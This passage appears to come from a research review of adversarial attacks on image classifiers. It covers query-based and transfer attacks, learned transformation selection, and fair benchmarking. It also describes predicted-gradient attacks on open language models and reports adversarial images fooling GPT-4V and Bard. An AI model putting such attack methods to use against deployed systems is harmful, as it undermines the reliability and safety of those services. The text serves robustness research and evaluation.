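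In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of this work, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) looked for noise that would keep fooling Inception-v3 under random rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. They again used NES, but maximised the target label's average log-probability over random rotations rather than its score on one image. They stopped once the noise worked on more than 90 of 100 random rotations.

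They did this for ten images, allowing twice as much noise as before. On average, the resulting images received the wanted label at 95.7% of rotations but took 3.78 million queries each, compared with 24,780 for the ordinary attack in the same paper. Ten images are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that an attacker without access to the inside of the model can build noise that still works after the image is transformed. Here the noise has to work despite the rotation, whereas in the attacks on combinations the attacker picks the rotation that does the most damage.

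### Noise and entrapment

An attack that follows estimated gradients can fail because the estimates are noisy or because the search has reached a local optimum. More queries reduce the noise, but halving the typical error takes four times as many queries. Extra queries don't help the search escape a local optimum, because the exact gradient leads there too. In the four-operation example, the attacker whose probabilities settled on a and b was following the exact gradient.

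*RamBoAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2021) was designed to address both problems in attacks where the attacker sees only the model's predicted label. The attacker starts with an image that already has the wanted label, then moves it as close as possible to the original while keeping that label. A local optimum is therefore an image that no small permitted change brings closer to the original.

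To show the problem, Vo and colleagues replaced the image with two numbers and drew a curved boundary between two classes. They ran three existing attacks 100,000 times each from the same starting point. Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the closest point on the other side of the boundary, and HopSkipJump found it in 2.5% of runs. RamBoAttack always ended at or near that point.

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump estimate gradients, but Boundary Attack, which takes a random walk along the boundary, also got trapped. Gradient estimation alone therefore can't explain why the attacks got trapped in this example. All three move in small steps, and Vo and colleagues note that a different starting point could have led all of them to the best answer.

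RamBoAttack works in three stages:

1. Follow an estimated gradient until it no longer brings the image much closer to the original.
2. Pick small square blocks of pixels at random and move them towards the original, keeping the change if the label stays the same. Make the moves smaller over time.
3. When this slows down too, return to estimated gradients for the final refinement.

The second stage doesn't need a gradient, so noisy gradient estimates can't send it in the wrong direction. It can also alter just a few blocks of the image, which can make progress when a small change to the whole image can't.

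Vo and colleagues tested RamBoAttack on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. They called a pair of images a hard case if an attack couldn't get within a chosen distance of the original in 50,000 queries. At distances of 0.9 to 1.1, RamBoAttack had about a tenth as many hard cases as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. Its advantage was smaller at shorter distances, with about a fifth as many hard cases at 0.8 and about half as many at 0.7.

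Some of the other comparisons used pairs on which the rival attacks had already failed, which favours RamBoAttack. In a check for this bias, using 115 pairs that were hard for RamBoAttack, it still did better than its rivals. On easier pairs it performed about as well as the others, and on models trained to resist pixel noise it was comparable to Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from escaping local optima. In one hard case, where the goal was to make the model classify a car as a dog, doubling the budget to 100,000 queries didn't help the existing attacks. They seem to have been stuck near a local optimum, but gradients shrink there, so noisier gradient estimates could also be the cause. Running the same attacks with exact gradients would separate the two causes. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that RamBoAttack can't guarantee finding the global optimum.

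### Searching the corners instead

Moon, An and Song (2019) argue in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* that the attacker doesn't need to estimate the gradient. They consider pixel-noise attacks in which each value may change by at most ε. If the loss is roughly linear, it is highest when every value changes by either +ε or −ε, which puts the image at a corner of the permitted region. Moon and colleagues found that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 mostly end up near these corners.

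This turns the attack into a yes-or-no choice for each value. With 268,203 values there are 2^268,203 corners, so trying them all is impossible. Moon and colleagues instead search as follows:

1. Divide the noise into large blocks, each with a single sign, and start with every block at −ε.
2. Switch blocks to +ε, starting with those that raise the loss most, until no switch helps.
3. Switch blocks back to −ε if that raises the loss.
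4. Split each block into four and repeat.

On ImageNet, the search begins with an 8 × 8 grid of blocks in each of three colour channels, or 192 choices, and many attacks succeed before the blocks become small. The search also saves queries by recording how much each switch helped earlier and rechecking only the most promising ones.

They compared their method with NES and with Bandits, a gradient estimator that reuses earlier estimates and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. All three methods need scores from the model. The untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded if they caused any error and were limited to 10,000 queries. The targeted attacks had to produce a chosen label and were limited to 100,000.

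| Method | Untargeted success | Average queries | Targeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 99.7% | 16,284 |
| Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 92.3% | 26,421 |
| Corner search | 98.5% | 722 | 99.9% | 7,485 |

The average query counts understate the difference in the untargeted attack, because the average for a method that succeeds on more images includes harder ones. On only the images that NES fooled, the corner search averaged 376 queries and NES averaged 1,660. The corner search had only one setting to tune, the initial block size, while the results of Bandits varied more with its settings.

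On a defended CIFAR-10 model, the corner search, which had no access to the gradient, succeeded on 48.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for an attack with exact gradients. The exact attack took only 20 steps, so it may have done better with more.

The corner search can also stop short of the best combination. Moon and colleagues prove that their basic procedure ends at a local optimum, where no single switch raises the loss. In their two-pixel example, changing one pixel raises the loss by 0.57, but changing it after the other raises the loss by 1.43. The pair c and d in the four-operation example shows a similar but stronger effect.

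Searching only the corners, where every parameter is at its minimum or maximum, works poorly for transformation settings. Rotation and two shifts have only eight corners, but the angles that fooled the ImageNet models were scattered throughout the range. The method works better for choosing operations. If their order is fixed and each is either included or left out, an attacker can switch operations on and off just as Moon and colleagues switch blocks.

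GenAttack also avoids gradients, running a genetic algorithm on the pixels instead. Alzantot and colleagues report that it needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on Inception-v3. They argue that it also works better against defences that process the image in a non-differentiable way, such as rounding its colours to fewer levels. Rounding erases many tiny changes, so a gradient estimate based on them can be badly wrong.

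### Recent gains in query efficiency

When the model returns scores, recent attacks still rely heavily on these older methods. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes gradient estimation and random search as the two common approaches. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) builds on six existing attacks, including NES, Bandits and Square Attack. Square Attack picks a random square of the image, sets its noise to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and keeps the change if the score improves. It therefore searches the same corners as Moon and colleagues' method, but without a systematic order.

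According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), powerful score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, whereas label-only attacks need thousands. The paper proposes a defence that randomly rescales the model's raw scores. Multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the top label unchanged but can hide the small score differences that an attacker needs to estimate a gradient.

Much of the recent progress has been in label-only attacks. Many of them choose a direction of noise and find how strong the noise must be before the label changes. If the label changes at strength 8 but not at 4, the attacker tries 6 and keeps narrowing the range. The attacker can then adjust the direction to reduce the required strength, which serves as a continuous measure of progress.

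Sign-OPT saves queries by checking whether a slightly different direction needs more or less noise, without measuring how much. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) argues that this makes the gradient estimate much less accurate. Its attack, Prior-OPT, adds the gradients of surrogate models as initial guesses and uses the target's labels to decide how to weight each one. A surrogate can then save many queries if it resembles the target, and should have little influence if it doesn't.

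*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) introduces two faster attacks of this kind. ARS-OPT needs only the target's labels, and PARS-OPT also needs surrogate models whose gradients the attacker can compute. The paper reports that the attacks used queries more efficiently than 13 existing attacks in tests on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a model based on CLIP, which matches images with text.

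*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes TtBA, an attack that uses the curvature of the class boundary to detect and escape local optima. The paper also notes that label-only methods based on gradient estimation still typically need many queries.

### Predicted gradients

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear formula to predict the gradient from a neural network's hidden states, the intermediate values it produces when processing an input. The attack therefore no longer needs a backward pass through the network.

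The method doesn't work on a hidden model, because the attacker has to read the model's internal states and compute exact gradients to train the predictor. It saves computing time rather than queries. An attacker could still use it to speed up work on a surrogate model.

Predicted gradients were tested on three open language models by making small changes to the numbers that represent the input text. On Qwen3-4B, they lowered the success rate of a one-step attack from 12.6% with exact gradients to 6.8%. But the attack could process about 12 times as many inputs per second, so it produced 4.11 successes per second, compared with 0.65 for exact gradients.

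Taking more steps helped attacks that used exact gradients much more than those that used predicted ones. On Qwen3-4B, ten steps raised the success rate to 35.6% with exact gradients but lowered it to 3.9% with predicted ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, going from one step to ten raised it from 24.5% to 72.1% with exact gradients and from 11.6% to 18.7% with predicted ones. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the prediction errors build up from step to step. A developer who needs many adversarial examples for training may prefer predicted gradients because they are faster, but exact gradients are better for a tester looking for the worst case. The predictor also needs retraining for each model and type of input. In one experiment, it took about 1,300 to 2,100 attacks to save as much time as the training had taken.

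Predicted gradients worked better when the attack checked the changes they suggested by running the model. In a second set of tests, the attack replaced whole tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. It used predicted gradients to propose replacements, then ran the model on the candidates and chose among them by their actual loss. Success rates were similar to those with exact gradients, and where the attacks succeeded at all, using predicted gradients produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second.

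## Learning which transformations to apply

An attacker who can't query the target can build pixel noise using a surrogate model, transforming the image before computing each gradient so that the noise transfers better to the target. The final image contains the noise but none of the transformations.

The best combination of transformations, meaning the one whose noise fools the most other models, may differ from image to image. For example, cropping could remove most of a small bird at the edge of a photograph but very little of a bus that fills the frame. The best combination may also change during the attack as noise builds up. If so, any fixed combination will be suboptimal for many images, even if the attacker chose it after testing many others.

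Testing every combination again for each image would be slow. With the 128 combinations Yun and colleagues tried, a ten-step attack would need at least 1,280 gradients per image instead of ten. The attacker would also need other models to test the results on, because almost every combination fools the surrogate. A method that learns to choose combinations could avoid most of this work. Four such methods appeared between 2021 and 2024. All learn on models the attacker controls and then attack a hidden one.

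### ATTA: noise against distortion

Wu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Adversarial Transformations*, argue that noise built with a few fixed transformations overfits to them and often fails under other distortions. They reject one remedy, collecting many transformations and tuning a combination for each image, because the computation could be prohibitive. They do not estimate how much computation it would take.

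Their attack, ATTA, replaces the list with a small neural network that takes in an image and returns a distorted version. The objective is

min over θ, max over x′, of J(f(T(x′; θ)), y)

where x′ is the image with noise, f is the surrogate, y is the correct label and J is the loss. T is now the distorting network, and θ holds its weights. No pixel value may change by more than 16 of its 255 levels, and the surrogate must still classify the distorted original correctly.

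The attacker chooses the noise to raise the loss and trains the network to lower it. Suppose the noise cuts the surrogate's probability for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.1. If the network learns a blur that brings the probability back to 0.9, the loss on the distorted image falls from 2.30 to 0.11. The attacker then has to find noise that survives the blur, after which the network may learn a different distortion. The training works as follows:

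1. Start with the unchanged image and random network weights.
2. Update the noise ten times to raise the sum of two losses, one on the noisy image and one on its distorted version. Clip the noise to the permitted range after each update.
3. Update the network's weights once to lower the loss on the distorted noisy image. Two further terms penalise errors on the distorted original and large differences between the noisy image and its distorted version.
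4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times.

The attacker then freezes the network and builds noise for each new image in ten steps, again raising the sum of the two losses.

The attacker can differentiate both the network and the surrogate exactly, so ATTA doesn't need to estimate gradients from samples. However, it only approximately solves the min-max problem, because ten updates may not find the most harmful noise before the network's weights change. The alternating updates may also settle on distortions that are not the hardest to survive.

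The network also restricts which distortions are possible. It has two layers, with filters 16 and 3 pixels wide, so each output pixel depends on an 18 by 18 patch of the input. It can blur, sharpen or recolour a picture, as Wu and colleagues' examples show, but it can't rotate a 299-pixel-wide picture by ten degrees, which would move pixels at the edge by about 26 pixels. Wu and colleagues argue that convolutional networks can produce such varied distortions that the solution should be close to the best one, which seems too optimistic for this network. ATTA avoids searching a list of combinations, but it also can't apply many of the operations that would have been on the list.

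A larger network made the attack less effective. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ATTA fooled Inception-v4 on 52.9% of images. Doubling the width of the first layer's filters reduced this to 31.6%, slightly below the 32.3% that the underlying attack achieved without any network. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The table shows the success rates of ATTA and two simpler attacks against three undefended models, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

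| Attack | ResNet-v2 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformations | 33.2% | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| Copies with scaled pixel values | 40.1% | 42.9% | 46.4% |
| ATTA | 44.8% | 52.9% | 53.2% |

ATTA beat all seven rival attacks in 23 of the 24 pairings of a surrogate with a different target. The exception was ResNet-v2 to Inception-v3, where its success rate was 64.3% and three simpler attacks reached between 65.2% and 67.3%. Adding ATTA's network to an attack that already combined resizing, shifting and scaling helped less, raising success rates by at most 5.2 points, and by at most 1.6 points when Inception-v3 was the surrogate. Fixed transformations therefore seem to provide much of the same benefit.

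### AutoMA and AITL: choosing before the attack starts

AutoMA, also from 2021, uses reinforcement learning to choose operations from a list. According to *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, AutoMA finds sequences of operations in advance and applies them during the attack. It trains its policy with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can change the policy.

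AITL, the method in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, chooses a combination of transformations for each image. To make each training example, it draws four of 20 transformations at random, uses them to build noise for an image on a surrogate model, and measures the fraction of 11 other models that the noise fools. A network learns to predict this success rate from the image and the four transformations.

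AITL also learns to convert each combination into a list of continuous numbers and back, so that it can follow a gradient. To attack a new image, it draws four operations at random, converts them into numbers, moves the numbers one step in the direction that raises the predicted success rate, and converts the result back into four operations. This uses the predictor's gradient to approximate the gradient of the true success rate.

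Allowing repeats, there are 20^4 = 160,000 possible sequences of four operations. AITL trained on 1,000 images for ten passes, which would be about 10,000 trials if each pass drew one combination per image, so the predictor must generalise from a very small sample. But the score it learns from is close to what the attacker wants, because it measures whether the noise transfers, whereas ATTA and L2T use the surrogate's loss. Measuring transfer requires 11 extra models, and AITL's tests used different models from its training.

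The tests compared AITL with a fixed combination of four operations and with random combinations drawn from the same 20 operations. Each method used five repetitions per step. The figures below average the published success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, excluding attacks on Inception-v3 itself.

| Choice of transformations | Six undefended models | Eleven defended models |
|---|---|---|
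| None | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| One fixed combination | 81.5% | 45.1% |
| Random combinations | 86.0% | 44.8% |
| AITL | 92.8% | 61.0% |

This is good evidence that choosing operations by their measured success can beat picking them at random, especially on defended models. But on undefended models, random choice alone gave most of the gain over using no transformations. The advantage on defended models was also smaller when the attacker built the noise on four surrogates at once, with AITL averaging 84.6%, the fixed combination 78.7% and random combinations 75.2%.

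The comparison doesn't establish that the best combination depends on the image. AITL could have done well by learning which operations are useful on almost any image. It chose one operation, multiplying the pixel values by a constant, more often than any other, and it relied more on geometric changes than on changes of colour. To test this, a researcher could take the combination that AITL predicted to be best on average and apply it to every image. If that did as well as AITL, a fixed combination would be enough.

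The same paper quotes AutoMA's published success rates on three of the undefended models as 91.2%, 91.0% and 82.5%. Random combinations scored 94.0%, 92.0% and 79.7% on those models. The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little, and they don't clearly show that AutoMA's reinforcement learning beat random choice.

### L2T: choosing again at every step

AITL chooses its transformations before the first step and keeps them throughout the attack, whereas L2T, the method in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, changes them as the noise builds up. To support this approach, the paper first reports a small test of five operations: cropping, rotation, shuffling blocks of the image, scaling the pixel values, and mixing in another image. The researchers generated noise using ResNet-18 and counted how many of nine other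 models it fooled.

Shuffling was the best single step on a picture of a dog. The best two-step sequence was cropping followed by scaling, which fooled six of the nine models. Sequences with shuffling fooled 0.2 fewer models on average than those with cropping. The best three-step sequence was shuffling, rotating and shuffling again. An attacker who starts with the best single operation and keeps it can therefore miss the best sequence.

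Choosing one of five operations at each of ten steps gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences. The full attack has many more because it applies two operations at each step, drawn from a pool of 100 (ten kinds of operation, each with ten settings). If repeats are allowed, there are 10,000 ordered pairs for each step and 10^40 sequences over ten steps.

L2T gives each operation a probability and works as follows:

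1. Draw ten pairs of operations according to the current probabilities.
2. Apply each pair to the current noisy image and compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss.
3. Average the ten gradients and add the result to a running total of earlier gradients.
4. Move each pixel value by 1.6 levels in the direction given by the sign of the total.
5. Compute the losses on the transformed versions of the new image, and use them to adjust the probabilities.
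6. Repeat for ten steps.

Ideally, the attacker would find the best probabilities for each step before moving on. L2T takes only one small step towards them:

new p ≈ p + ρ × g

where p is the list of probabilities, g is the estimated gradient of the expected loss with respect to p, and ρ, the learning rate, is 0.01.

L2T chooses both the noise and the transformation probabilities to raise the surrogate's loss, whereas ATTA's network learns transformations that lower the loss the noise is trying to raise. Suppose the loss on a noisy image is 0.2 after blurring and 3 after cropping. ATTA's network would move towards blurring, because the noise doesn't yet survive it, while L2T would move towards cropping, where the loss is already high. L2T may therefore compute more of its gradients on transformations that the noise already survives.

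A high loss may also come from damage to the picture itself. L2T's pool includes multiplying every pixel value by 1/1,024, which leaves the picture almost black. The surrogate would probably misclassify such a picture even without noise. ATTA penalises errors on the distorted original to discourage this, but L2T's objective has no such term.

L2T's own two-step example is a good argument for searching over whole sequences, but L2T adjusts one step at a time. Its update uses only the loss at the current step, so it can't learn that cropping is a good first step because scaling will follow. The example is also small, and a lead of 0.2 models could change if the researchers repeated the test with different random crops and shuffles.

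### An extra weight on likely combinations

L2T's formula for adjusting the probabilities appears to be biased. The expected loss is the sum of P(c) × L(c) over all combinations c, where P(c) is the probability of drawing c and L(c) is the loss it gives. Its gradient is the sum of L(c) × ∇P(c), with each combination counted once.

L2T evaluates this formula only on the combinations it has drawn. Since it draws likely combinations more often, they count more than once. On average, the update follows the sum of

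P(c) × L(c) × ∇P(c)

which is the gradient of half the sum of P(c)² × L(c), a different objective from the expected loss. The score-function estimator corrects for this by using the gradient of log P(c) instead.

For example, suppose the attacker applies one operation at a time, with probability 0.8 for cropping and 0.2 for scaling. Cropping gives a loss of 1 and scaling a loss of 2, so the attacker should raise the probability of scaling. Under the published formula, the average update is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for cropping and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for scaling. When the probabilities have to add up to 1, these updates raise the probability of cropping instead. With these losses, this happens whenever the probability of cropping is above two-thirds.

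The extra weighting creates a local optimum in this example. With the correct gradient there is none, because moving weight to the better operation always raises the expected loss. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) describes L2T as using the policy gradient from reinforcement learning, but the standard policy gradient uses log P. This analysis is based on the published formula, and the software may do something else. The printed algorithm is incomplete in any case, because it draws the starting values of p from a normal distribution, which produces negative numbers, and gives no step that turns them into probabilities.

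The bias probably does little harm over ten steps, because the probabilities change so little. Suppose all 100 operations start at 1% and a drawn pair gives a loss of 10, meaning the surrogate assigns the correct label a probability of about 0.00005. The published update then adds 0.01 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the probability of each of the two operations, raising it from 1% to 1.1%. With ten pairs per step, the whole attack draws 200 operations, about two draws per operation in the pool. The bias could matter more in a longer attack or with a higher learning rate.

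### How much does L2T gain from learning?

The L2T researchers tested their method on 1,000 ImageNet images, using each of ten classifiers in turn as the surrogate. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the attacks had these average success rates across the ten models.

| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No transformations | 54.3% |
| Random choice of operations | 52.35% |
| ATTA | 40.9% |
| AutoMA | 78.6% |
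| AITL | 80.7% |
| SIA, random operations on blocks of the image | 82.3% |
| BSR, random shuffling and rotation of blocks | 83.0% |
| L2T, one pair of operations per step | 75.7% |
| L2T, ten pairs per step | 90.0% |

These averages include ResNet-18, which L2T fooled every time. On the nine hidden models alone, L2T with ten pairs averaged 88.9%. It had the highest average with every surrogate, although with Inception-v3 it led BSR by only about four points.

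L2T is clearly a strong attack, but it is much less clear that learning makes it strong. The paper's evidence for learning is that L2T beats random choice by almost 38 points, but the paper doesn't report how many samples per step the random baseline used. Averaging over more samples improved L2T from 75.7% with one pair per step to 82.1% with two and 87.5% with five. If the baseline used only one sample, it should be compared with the 75.7% result, and about 14 points of the gap come from sampling.

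Learning is also unlikely to explain the remaining 23 points. With one pair per step, L2T draws only 20 operations in the whole attack, so it never tries at least 80 of the 100. If each draw raises an operation's probability by about a tenth, the choices stay close to random until the end. Unequal starting probabilities wouldn't help, since they contain no information about which operations work. Either the software learns much faster than it would under the published formula, or the random baseline differed from L2T in some other way.

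The baseline also looks weak because random choice averaged only 2.4 points more than using no transformations, across the nine surrogates for which the paper gives a figure. In the AITL experiments, random combinations doubled the success rate on undefended models. DIM, an older attack that randomly resizes and pads the image, scored 69.6% with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, without any learning. Random choice may do poorly partly because L2T's pool contains so many destructive operations, but L2T starts from the same pool.

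Running L2T again with the learning rate set to zero and everything else unchanged would show how much learning adds. The attack would still draw pairs from the same pool and average the same number of gradients, so any drop in success rate would be due to the lack of learning. If the rate barely changed, the attack's success would come mainly from the pool and the use of pairs, both of which clearly matter. With ten samples, applying two operations instead of one raised the average success rate from 82.6% to 90.0%, and removing scaling from the pool lowered it by 23.5%.

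Results from longer attacks are weak evidence that learning helps. Extending the attack from ten steps to 100 raised L2T's success rate from 89.4% to 94.7%, while BSR's stayed close to 83.9%. More steps give L2T's probabilities longer to adapt, but they also mean more draws from a varied pool of transformations, which could help even without any learning.

ATTA's position in the table is probably too low. In this rerun, ATTA fooled Inception-v3 on only 50.9% of images when Inception-v3 was also the surrogate, whereas Wu and colleagues reported 100%. The rerun may have computed gradients from only the distorted image, while the original method also uses the undistorted one. Results for older attacks also differ widely between papers. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the same limit on noise, DIM's success rate against a denoising defence was 79.5% in the ATTA paper and 15.8% in the AITL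 paper. A difference of a few points between results from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

The researchers also generated noise using four surrogate models at once and tested the images on commercial systems of the time. L2T's success rate was 86.5% on Google's image service and 82.7% on Microsoft's, compared with 79.4% and 69.8% for the best rival methods. It was 96.7% on GPT-4V and 99.9% on Bard, two early chatbots that accepted images. The chatbot figures may be inflated by mistakes that the noise didn't cause. In the paper's example, GPT-4V identified an unperturbed photograph of a bee-eater as a kingfisher, and Bard identified it as most likely a hummingbird.

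### Attacks since L2T

Some later attacks combine many operations without learning which to prefer. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) groups AITL and L2T with SIA and a newer attack, OPS, as methods that combine or select operations. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) gives a version of OPS that draws a set of operations and a set of small random changes to the image, then averages the gradients over every pairing of the two. Ten of each would require 100 gradients per step, plus one for the image without either. This version never updates its sampling rule, so it relies on drawing many samples.

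Other researchers use earlier gradients to guide the sampling. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, consider attacks that average gradients over random points near the current image. Averaging helps the attacker find flat regions of the loss, where noise tends to transfer better, but independent random points can give an unstable direction and a lower maximum. Their method, GGS, chooses each new point using the gradient at the previous one:

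next point = current image + |r| × sign(previous gradient)

Here r is a fresh random number for each pixel value. If the last gradient was positive for a pixel, the next point raises that pixel's value by a random amount. Niu and colleagues also considered using the sum of all earlier gradients, but argue that a few bad early samples could then pull every later one in the wrong direction. They report better transfer than earlier leading attacks, both on classifiers and on models that process images and text. GGS learns less than L2T because it carries over only the latest gradient and doesn't choose between transformations.

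*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) adjusts the numbers from which an image generator produces a picture, instead of choosing from a list of operations. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its average success rate on hidden models was 89.9%, compared with 83.4% for the best competing method. The lead was larger on four transformer-based models, at 86.5% against 72.8%. The overall lead was only 1.8 percentage points with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, but 19.1 points with VGG16, an older design.

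*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) also uses nested optimisation, running one search inside another. Increasing two of the attack's step counts to 3 raised its average gain in success rate across ten target models from 21.2% to 35.27%, and its average running time from 1.96 to 2.91 seconds. The gains in success rate come from improving how the attack optimises the noise, so they aren't evidence that learning which transformations to apply helps.

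Learned selection still does well in recent comparisons, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* places AITL among the strongest transformation-based attacks. The strongest evidence for learning is still that AITL outperforms random combinations with the same number of repetitions, although that number excludes the trials on 11 other models that AITL needed for training.

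## Whether learned search wins at equal cost

A learned attack usually beats its rivals in the paper that introduces it, but it may also have had more operations to choose from, more gradients per step or more tuning. For example, L2T's lead of almost 38 points over random choice is hard to interpret without knowing how many samples per step the random version used. To find out whether learning helps, researchers have to give both methods the same resources and change only how they choose combinations.

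### What to hold fixed

Both methods should search the same operations, with the same range for each setting. They also need the same limit on distortion, measured on images that an attacker could send. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the review from February 2026, reports that several studies tested images stored as floating-point numbers. An ordinary image file stores whole-number colour levels, so saving the image can round away some of the noise.

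If the attacks use a surrogate, they should all use one with the same architecture and weights. The review notes that the newer weights for the ResNet classifiers in torchvision, a popular software library, are more robust than the old ones. Two papers that attack "ResNet-50" may therefore have attacked different models.

The query count should include every query to the target, even those used to rank combinations before the attack begins. OASIS, for instance, could score up to 330 chains on its local model before attacking anything else.

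An attack's step count is a poor measure of how many gradients it computes. A ten-step attack that averages gradients over 20 transformed copies at each step computes 200 gradients, while one without copies computes ten. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes giving every method the same number of transformed copies. Even then, some methods may get less information from their copies than others, because copies that look different to a person may produce almost the same response in the surrogate's early layers, making their gradients largely redundant.

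Tuning is the easiest kind of effort to overlook when comparing search methods. Researchers who try 50 settings for their own method but run competing methods at default settings have put much more search into their own.

### Three reasons for a higher score

A new attack can score higher because it has a larger attack space, searches the same space better, or uses more computation. A tester can separate these effects by changing one factor at a time, as in this invented example.

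| Operations available | How the attack chooses | Gradients per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At random | 1 | 60% |
| 10 | At random | 10 | 74% |
| 100 | At random | 10 | 82% |
| 100 | By learning | 10 | 85% |

Of the 25 points gained between the first and last rows, 14 come from extra gradients, eight from extra operations and three from learning. A paper that reported only those two rows would make the whole gain appear to come from learning. The split can depend on the order of the changes, since a large pool of operations may be of little use to an attack that samples only one per step. The comparison between the last two rows matters most for judging learning, because only learning differs between them.

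Published results often fit one of these explanations better than the others. When Hsiung and colleagues added rotation to an attack on colour, accuracy fell because the attack space grew. L2T did better with ten pairs of operations per step than with one, but it also computed ten times as many gradients. Worst-of-10 and gradient ascent searched the same rotations and shifts, and worst-of-10 did better with much less computation, so it was the better search.

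### Spreading the cost of training

A method with a separate training stage becomes cheaper per image as the attacker uses it on more images. Suppose a learned method needs 500,000 gradients for training and 80 for each image afterwards. Enumeration tests 128 combinations on each image, with ten gradients per combination, or 1,280 in total. These numbers are invented. The learned method saves 1,200 gradients per image, so it breaks even after

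500,000 / (1,280 − 80) ≈ 417 images.

For 100 images, the learned method needs 5,080 gradients per image, including training, which is about four times as many as enumeration. For 10,000 images, it needs 130 per image, or about a tenth as many as enumeration. An attacker who had to retrain it for a new surrogate every 300 images would always need more gradients than with enumeration.

But the attacker can also spread the compute for enumeration over many images. Testing the 128 combinations on 100 sample images takes 128,000 gradients. The attacker can then apply the best combination to every other image at ten gradients each. For 10,000 further images, this takes 228,000 gradients in total, compared with 1.3 million for the learned method. The learned method takes more gradients both to set up and to run, so it uses more compute however many images the attacker targets. It is worth using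 only if it has a higher success rate.

The fixed combination used less than a fifth of the learned method's computation, so a higher success rate alone doesn't show that the learned method is better. With equal computation, the attacker could compute another 107 gradients per image for the fixed combination, enough to average over 11 transformed copies at every step instead of one. The learned method has an advantage only if it also beats this stronger version.

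L2T learns during the attack itself, so it has no upfront training computation to spread over many images. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* presents this as an efficiency advantage over other learned attacks, which train an additional network. However, L2T starts with new probabilities for each image, so what it learns on one image doesn't reduce the computation needed for the next.

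### How access and time can reverse a ranking

An attack that uses surrogate models can look better than a rival simply because the rival has none. ODS-RGF, for example, uses gradients from four surrogates to choose the directions in which it changes the image, but its inventors compared it with Square Attack, which needs no surrogate. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first builds noise on the surrogates and runs Square Attack only on images where that noise fails to fool the target.

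| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as the original Square Attack but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square. The comparison with the original Square Attack still helps someone choose between an attack with surrogates and one without, but it doesn't show that ODS-RGF makes better use of surrogates.

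The average is probably low because many images needed no search. If 95% of images fooled the target on the first query and the rest took 2,317 queries each, the average would also be 117. A tester who wants to compare the searches themselves should therefore report separate results for the images that didn't transfer.

Suya and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change when they get equal time instead of equal numbers of steps. They built targeted noise on surrogates and tested it on DenseNet201, an image classifier. Over 100 steps, the SMI-FGSM attack did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. With enough steps, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% at 40 steps to nearly 80%, in less time than a third attack, Admix-FGSM, took to run 40 steps.

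Running time depends on the hardware and on how well the software is written, so it isn't a perfect measure either. More steps don't always help. On a classifier trained to resist pixel noise, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogate kept rising. An attacker who can't query the target has no reliable way to tell when to stop, because the noise fools the surrogate almost immediately.

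### A shared benchmark for transfer attacks

The February 2026 review tested attacks under the same conditions. Each attack used ResNet-50 to generate noise for 1,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 of 255 levels over ten steps. The review then tested the noise on eight undefended classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, and five defences. All the transformation attacks that did not change the optimisation procedure were built on MI-FGSM, which adds a running total of earlier gradients to each step. The table shows average success rates across all 13 models for MI-FGSM and some of the 19 transformation attacks.

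| Attack | Transformations | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 38.3% |
| ATTA | Distortions from a trained network | 40.2% |
| SIM | Copies with scaled pixel values | 47.9% |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 49.6% |
| DEM | Several resized copies | 68.1% |
| AITL | Operations predicted for each image | 68.1% |
| SIA | Random operations on blocks | 71.1% |
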